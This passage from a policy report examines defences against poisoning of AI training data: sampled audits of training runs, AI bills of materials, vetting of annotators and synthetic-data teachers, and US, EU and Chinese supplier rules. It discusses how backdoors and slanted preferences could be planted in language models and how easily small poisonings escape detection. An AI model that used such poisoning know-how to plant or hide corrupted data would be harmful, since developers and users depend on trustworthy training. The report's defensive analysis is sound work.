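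Another scheme takes less computation because an auditor repeats only samples of the training run. Before training, the developer commits to a hash of the data in training order, along with the settings and random numbers. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals. An auditor later picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results. The chance of picking an interval that included undeclared data follows the same formula as the chance of finding a poisoned document in a random sample.

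Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the developer secretly added 250 documents at random points, altering about 22% of the intervals. Repeating 20 randomly chosen intervals would take about 2% of the original computation and would include at least one altered interval 99% of the time. If the developer had put all 250 documents into five intervals, the chance would be only about 10%.

The auditor might still miss hidden data, because computer chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same training. The auditor has to accept small differences in the weights, and one short document among millions might change them by less than the accepted amount. Such a scheme is more likely to reveal a large hidden dataset than 250 hidden pages. The auditor also needs access to the data for each interval, which a company may consider nearly as sensitive as the full set.

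Heron would pass this test because its developer declared the archive and the comparisons. The proof would confirm that the model was trained on both bad items. Proof of training data protects customers from a dishonest developer, but Heron's developer is the victim of dishonest sources. Such proof would be more useful to an air force that wanted to adopt another country's model.

The NSA and its partners instead advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. This promise covers only problems that have been discovered, so Heron's developer could sign it in good faith, since nobody has yet found the dam article or the bad label.

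The hidden markers that Bouaziz and colleagues developed could reveal a dataset that the developer left off the list. But they work only for data that its owner marked in advance, so they cannot show that the list is complete.

### How well the tools fit each source

The three main sources of training data differ in who could start a reliable record.

| Source | Who can sign first | What to record | What still passes |
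|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Usually the crawler | Address, time of capture, later processing | A false article |
| Contracted label | The worker | Instructions, both answers, the choice, any edits | A deliberate wrong choice |
| Synthetic text | Whoever runs the teacher model | Teacher's exact version, prompts, settings, filters | A biased answer |

The NSA and its partners acknowledge that a web crawl has no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original version to compare with the copy. A developer also cannot treat a large change to a page as a warning sign, because honest owners often rewrite their pages.

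The agencies mainly suggest looking for agreement, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if the same picture and caption appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to corrupt many sites instead of one. This should work fairly well against someone who has bought a single lapsed domain, but much less well against a government, since the Pravda network alone has about 150 sites. Official Chinese text has also spread far beyond government and news sites, so counting websites could make it look independently confirmed. The rule would exclude a local newspaper's accurate report if no other site had covered the story.

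The agencies advise organizations that cannot carefully check web-crawled data to avoid using it until some system of trust exists. This is realistic for a hospital building a small diagnostic tool, but it would remove most of the data for a general-purpose language model.

Content credentials could eventually provide part of that system. They attach signed information to a picture or other file about who made it, what tools they used and how they edited it. The NSA and its partners recommend them, but note that they provide context and cannot prove that the content is true. A state broadcaster could attach accurate credentials to its own propaganda. The signature might still help a developer recognize the same article on another site, if whoever copied the article kept the signature and the software that turns web pages into plain text preserved it.

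Contracted labels suit these tools much better because the developer can require record-keeping in the contract. The record should include the instructions given to workers, since honest workers will produce slanted labels if a manager has changed those instructions. The developer should also check where the vendor is incorporated, who owns it and whether a foreign government could influence it. Sherman calls this approach "Know Your Supplier" and borrows from the checks that banks and exporters make on their customers.

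The proposal also involves checking whether the apparent supplier made the data. Sherman gives the example of a university website that offers datasets for public download. A buyer might trust the university without realizing that it hosts files for other people, or that strangers can upload to the site. The same checks would have been useful to Toloka's foreign customers while Yandex owned the platform, but they would not have shown whether anyone had altered a label.

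Detailed records about annotators are themselves a security risk. A file with the name, nationality and work history of everyone who labels data for a leading lab would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe or threaten. The Mercor breach suggests that vendors cannot always protect these records. Vendors could reduce the risk by giving customers a number for each worker instead of a name, and revealing the name only when an investigation required it. This would make it easier for a dishonest vendor to invent workers, so an outside auditor might have to check that a sample of the numbers belonged to real people.

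Synthetic data is easy to document if the developer runs the teacher model itself. Heron's developer can record a hash of the Chinese model's weights, every prompt, the settings and the filters it applied afterward. An auditor could use this record to regenerate some of the text and confirm that nobody had altered it. If the teacher is an online service, the developer cannot compute a hash of its weights and may not know when the provider changes them.

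Even a perfect record of this kind traces data back only one step. It shows which teacher model wrote an answer about Taiwan, but not why the model gave that answer, unless the teacher has a bill of materials too. Knowing the teacher is still useful because hidden preferences pass between models much more strongly when the teacher and student share the same initial weights. A developer could reduce the risk by choosing a teacher with different initial weights.

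A dataset record can also omit the teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher only scores it, so a list of who wrote the text would name only the student. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's description of a model partly covers this case because it includes any earlier models the developer used for distillation. The description does not specifically mention prompts, but a developer could record them as part of the method for creating synthetic data.

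For all three sources, provenance works best alongside inspection of the data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the March revision, lists advice to quarantine outside data among the additions. A developer would keep the data on an isolated system, scan it automatically for poisoning and other malicious content, and move it to internal systems only if it passed. Isolation protects the developer's network well, but protection against poisoning depends on the scanner, and existing filters often miss false text that reads fluently.

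### Who has adopted them

Friedman and Leiserson say that AI bills of materials are past the purely conceptual phase but still at an early stage of practical use. Several companies sell tools for creating them, and at least two open-source projects offer free ones. More than one major contractor claims to keep them internally already, possibly because it expects governments to require them.

The two most common formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have ways to record datasets, models and their lineage. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, and the security group OWASP and the standards body Ecma are responsible for CycloneDX. But companies have not agreed on which information to record, so two bills in the same format may contain very different things.

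There appears to be no public count of how many AI developers produce a bill of materials, and no study of how accurate the bills are. Hashes are a simpler tool, but only some large image datasets come with them. The Allen Institute for AI published much more about Olmo 3 than any bill of materials would require, but it is a nonprofit and has less reason to keep its methods from competitors.

Buyers have also had little public evidence that they need these records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says joint reporting has "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it does not name a case or say whether a government was responsible.

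Friedman and Leiserson doubt that developers will agree on a standard unless customers ask for one. But if governments demand bills of materials before anyone has agreed on the contents, suppliers will have to prepare a different version for each buyer and may oppose the idea. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want companies, researchers and officials to draft the minimum contents together while governments commit to a timetable for requiring them. Bills of materials for ordinary software followed a similar path. The US government published its first list of minimum contents in 2021, and by June 2026 one company's tracker listed 88 related standards and regulations.

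## Laws and contract rules on who may supply data

Governments can also decide by law who may handle data. Most American rules of this kind limit data going to rival countries, which protects secrets and personal information. Far fewer rules cover incoming data, which is the route for poisoning attacks.

### The Justice Department's program

The most detailed American rule is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect on April 8, 2025. It limits how Americans may share data related to the US government, or large amounts of sensitive personal data, with six "countries of concern", which CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. It also limits sharing with "covered persons". According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, these include people living in those countries, companies based there, and companies at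 least half owned by such companies.

The program forbids some deals, such as selling Americans' location records in bulk to a Chinese company, and allows others under conditions. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) puts vendor, employment and investment agreements in the second group.

An American hospital network that hires a firm in Shanghai to mark tumors on the X-rays of 20,000 patients must follow a federal program's security requirements, which are meant to keep the firm from seeing data it could link to a patient. The requirements do not cover the quality of the marks, so the firm could deliberately leave every tenth tumor unmarked without violating the program.

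The program does not apply if the hospital buys a finished set of labeled X-rays of Chinese patients from the same firm. A covered transaction must give a country of concern or a covered person access to American data, according to the legal text in CustomsMobile's *Covered data transaction*.

Even for outgoing data, the program does not cover most of what AI vendors sell. Dagher points out that it excludes data unrelated to an individual, including trade secrets, so a vendor can sell a simulated office to a Chinese lab. He wants the president to extend the program to custom-made training data. Vendors could not sell to listed Chinese developers, and would have to find out who owned any other customer and what it planned to train. Public datasets would stay exempt, partly to avoid conflict with the First Amendment. To help with enforcement, Dagher would rely on existing whistleblower rewards,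 which can pay 10% to 30% of the penalties. His proposal would not address poisoned data sold to American labs.

Hovde is one of the few to propose restrictions against both leaks and poisoning. She would require foreign investors in certain American annotation companies to notify CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, which would mainly prevent leaks. To prevent poisoning, she wants the Commerce Department to use its power over technology from foreign adversaries against annotation firms that a rival controls. Commerce has used this power to ban Russian antivirus software and Chinese software in connected cars, but it does not appear to have used it against an annotation firm.

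### Defense contracts and Congress

Anyone who labels classified images for the US government needs a security clearance, which is normally available only to American citizens. Export rules also prohibit sharing much technical data about weapons with foreign nationals without a government license. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, awarded a labeling contract worth up to $708 million to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that advertises cleared employees in the United States.

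Clearances exist mainly to prevent leaks, but they also make poisoning harder. Investigators look into an applicant's foreign contacts and debts, and cleared labelers work under their real names. These safeguards did not apply to the labeling of Google's drone images for Project Maven, because the images were apparently unclassified. Clearances also protect only the labels that cleared people make. If an agency fine-tunes a public model, the model may already have been poisoned through data from the web or from its developer's contractors.

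The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek and by certain other companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and bars contractors from using it in Pentagon work, with some exceptions. The ban concerns finished models, and it is much less clear whether it covers an American model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers.

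The same act orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, and lists data poisoning among the risks to address. That is probably the most direct reference to poisoning in American procurement law. Contractors will have new duties only once the Pentagon puts the framework into its contracts.

Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that other contractor rules were close to final in October. These would require contractors of any nationality to follow federal security standards for sensitive but unclassified information and to report breaches within 72 hours. But the main standard behind the rules focuses on confidentiality, so a contractor could comply fully and still deliver corrupted labels.

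The November 2026 House report goes further, but its 12 recommendations are not law. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one recommendation would keep Chinese models out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure and, with few exceptions, out of federal agencies' systems and their contractors' government work. According to Scale's Fenkell, the committees asked Congress only to examine American vendors' sales of data to Chinese labs.

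The House Homeland Security Committee's foreword compares Chinese models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison works better for models in daily use than for data, because a supplier cannot switch off a finished dataset or raise its price once a developer has it. But bad data can be harder to find and remove than an antenna, and a developer that has trained on it may have to train again.

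Rep. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, wants data vendors to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. In an August New York Post story, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), he raised a concern about leakage, objecting to companies selling "our best human expertise" to firms tied to the Chinese military. His demand, taken literally, covers only customers that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies, such as Tencent, although the Post described it as covering work for China generally.

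The demand might also slightly reduce the risk of poisoning, because a vendor with no Chinese customers or staff gives Beijing less to threaten. But Mercor, for example, gets so little of its revenue from Chinese customers that threatening it would give Beijing little leverage. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) used the same small share to argue that American politicians were overreacting.

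### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have appropriate measures against attempts to manipulate their training data. Article 10 requires their developers to keep track of where the data came from and how they labeled and cleaned it. These duties apply whether the data comes from inside or outside the EU. The Act set August 2026 as their starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

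Makers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission gained the power to fine violators a year later. The official template covers the main public datasets, the models that generated any synthetic data, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content.

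That list of domains could help expose propaganda sites. In the *Organize the Web* sample, only about one domain in 800 supplied more than 1,000 documents, so a propaganda site with tens of thousands of pages should easily make the top tenth. The list would not reveal planted comments, because it would name only the sites that hosted them. The template also lets developers describe many private datasets in general terms, so readers may not find out which firm ranked a model's answers.

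The summary is only a disclosure requirement, and its main purpose is to help copyright holders learn whether a developer used their work. It also depends on companies cooperating, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that large developers are getting around it.

China regulates incoming data in much more detail. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services to the public to use data from lawful sources, train their annotators and check samples of the annotators' labels. A technical standard from 2024 added specific tests, and national standards on training data and annotation followed in November 2025. The national standards are formally voluntary, but providers have good reason to follow them when they seek official approval for a public chatbot.

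Under the 2024 standard, a provider should reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider should also have people check at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% of them must pass. The standard separates the jobs of labeling and reviewing, and requires a reviewer to approve every label that concerns safety.

The last requirement would hinder a dishonest annotator working alone. The sampling tests would be almost useless against a backdoor. If a corpus of 100 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a sample of 4,000 would include any of them only about 1% of the time, and the corpus would pass even then. The tests make more sense as censorship, because their definition of illegal content includes political material that the Communist Party forbids, which could be common enough to appear in a sample.

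Chinese officials also worry about sabotage. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security publicly warned that polluted training data could cause harmful decisions in fields such as finance and medicine. It said a model's harmful output rises by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text is false, and by 7.2% when 0.001% is. These figures appear to come from the American *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation, so they are not evidence that anyone has attacked a Chinese model.

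In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) argues that Beijing's rules for developers show it fears that foreign models may carry their makers' worldviews or hidden triggers. He expects Chinese officials to have noticed the 250-document experiment. He also mentions leaked Anthropic code that contains a poisoning subroutine, presumably meant to spoil the data of competitors who copied answers from Anthropic's models. If so, an American company has already prepared a defensive form of the poisoning that Beijing fears.

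China is also considering limits on data leaving the country. Dagher cites a report that the commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about keeping important training data in China. Hovde writes that Chinese companies sometimes have to use data processed in mainland China. This requirement excludes foreign annotators, whatever its purpose. But China still wants foreign data, even though it distrusts it. *China's AI Policies*, a survey of the country's rules up to May 2026, describes wider access to data, including across borders, as central to the current Five-Year Plan.

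The table shows which way each measure works. "Disclosure" means that a developer only has to publish information.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department program | Data going out | In force | Leakage |
| Dagher's extension to training data | Data going out | Proposal | Leakage |
| Clearances for classified labeling | Data going out, and who makes the labels coming in | In force | Leakage |
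| Rules on sensitive unclassified information | Data going out | Close to final in October | Leakage |
| Defense act's ban on certain foreign models | Models coming in | In force | Foreign control |
| Defense act's security framework | Both directions | Order to the Pentagon to write it | Leakage and poisoning |
| House call to examine data sales | Data going out | Recommendation | Leakage |
| House call to bar Chinese models | Models coming in | Recommendation | Foreign control |
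| McCaul's demand | Data going out | Demand, not a bill | Leakage |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Data coming in | Law, with a proposed delay | Poisoning and data quality |
| EU summary of training content | Disclosure | In force | Copyright |
| China's data and annotation standards | Data coming in | In effect, formally voluntary | Forbidden content |

American officials have some reason to put leakage first, since vendors' sales to Chinese labs are well documented and nobody has publicly documented a state poisoning a vendor's data. Rules about leakage are also easier to write, because an investigator can establish that a company sold a dataset to Alibaba but would have trouble proving that an annotator chose the worse answer on purpose.

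### The case for excluding a country

The best reason to exclude suppliers from a rival country is that its government can force them to cooperate. China's intelligence law also requires Chinese firms to keep secret what they learn about intelligence work, so even a reputable firm in Shanghai with an honest manager could not legally warn its American customer about an order to change labels.

Customers would have trouble investigating a Chinese data-labeling firm. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that does background research on businesses, and detained five employees. An auditor who asked a labeling firm about its contacts with the security services might run a similar risk.

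Foreign pressure can improve inspectors' access. For years China kept American regulators from fully inspecting the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. The regulators gained full access in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. Such access would be less useful for checking preference data, because inspectors can compare a company's accounts with its bank records but have no similar record of why someone preferred one answer to another.

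These arguments support excluding the territory of a few governments, but not a rule that admits only American workers, which would also exclude Kenya, India and Poland.

### What exclusion would cost

Speakers of some languages would be the hardest suppliers to replace. A developer can find Russian speakers in Latvia or Germany, but most people who speak Uyghur live in China. A model trained without their help would probably handle the language worse, and its developer would have fewer people who could recognize planted propaganda. The Chinese gambling and pornography phrases in OpenAI's token vocabulary show what can happen when few people check the text. A broad exclusion could therefore make some poisoning harder to detect.

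Hovde favors restricting firms that a rival controls, but she also thinks American developers generally need to be free to buy data abroad. She warns of "blind spots" if they lose access to whole regions. If Indian annotation firms grow, she would rather have the United States than China as their most important customer, because Americans could then press them to improve security.

The extra cost of restricting suppliers depends on the type of rule. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take about 8,300 hours. Wages for that work would total about $17,000 at $2 an hour, slightly more than Sama paid its workers in Nairobi, or $250,000 at the $30 an hour that Surge's platform paid. The difference would be negligible for a leading lab that spends $1 billion a year on data, but significant for a university building a Swahili model. A rule that excluded only China and Russia would not change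 the price of Kenyan labor.

The more expensive option may not be safer. For $250,000, including overheads, the university could probably have firms in several countries label the same comparisons independently, so that no single government could control the result. If it used a single American firm instead, one dishonest manager could corrupt all the labels.

A domestic address is also weak evidence of who does the work. In June 2025 the Justice Department said North Korean IT workers had used false or stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Helpers in the United States hosted company laptops so that the workers would appear to be there. In one case, people abroad gained access to export-controlled data at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The workers mostly wanted money, but a saboteur could get a labeling job the same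 way. A rule that requires workers to be in the United States prevents this only if someone verifies who is doing the work.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, questions whether the Pentagon has enough data about companies' proprietary systems to vet them and monitor their performance. Buying from an American company does not solve this problem if the company keeps its training data secret.

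### Judging workers by nationality

Rules about a country can easily turn into rules about its citizens. The Justice Department's program mostly avoids this by classifying people by where they live and who employs them. A Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin and works for a German company is normally not a covered person. The automatic categories also exclude "US persons", according to UW Research's *Covered Persons*, and that term includes anyone in the United States.

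This approach is fairer than one based on citizenship and fits the risk better. The Chinese government can give orders to an American who runs a labeling office in Shanghai much more easily than to a Chinese citizen in Berlin. The approach is imperfect because a government can threaten relatives who stayed behind, but checking passports would not remove that risk, since such threats can also affect people who changed citizenship long ago.

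American law allows citizenship requirements for some defense work, and employers sometimes apply them too widely. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had unnecessarily discriminated against workers who were not US citizens. An annotator in another country usually has no such protection. A platform can close the accounts of everyone from one country without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and people who fled that country's government would lose work too.

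### Rules about access and checking

The alternative is to regulate what a supplier can do, wherever it is. Sherman's "Know Your Supplier" checks, from the Atlantic Council (2025) brief, fit this approach when they cover a supplier's security practices.

A ban on Chinese suppliers would bar the London company that trains Heron from using the Brazilian translation firm, which has a Chinese parent, and the Chinese model that writes synthetic text. It would not have stopped the false report about the dam or the dishonest comparison from Kenya, since neither has any connection to China.

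Rules about access would let Heron's developer keep all five suppliers but give each less power. One group of annotators would write requests and another would rank the answers. The developer would choose which comparisons to send to a second firm, so the first firm could not predict which ones would be sent. A separate translator would check some of the Brazilian firm's work. The contracts could also require suppliers to report suspected tampering within 72 hours, as the pending American rules would for breaches.

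These measures might have caught the Kenyan worker, especially if the bad answer was part of a pattern. They would be much less reliable against a government that controlled the vendor and needed only a few hundred bad labels, because honest disagreement between the two firms could easily hide that many. The case for excluding a country is strongest in this situation, since neither a contract nor checking a sample gives much protection.

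Under Hovde's suggested test, any foreign supplier is acceptable if it gains more from a good reputation than from obeying a government that wants bad data, and if American developers do not depend on it for any critical type of data. A Polish studio that builds coding tasks would normally pass. A Chinese firm might pass if it labeled street signs for a mapping app, but it would fail if it labeled targets for an air force. With the street signs, a government would have little reason to interfere and the developer could easily switch suppliers.
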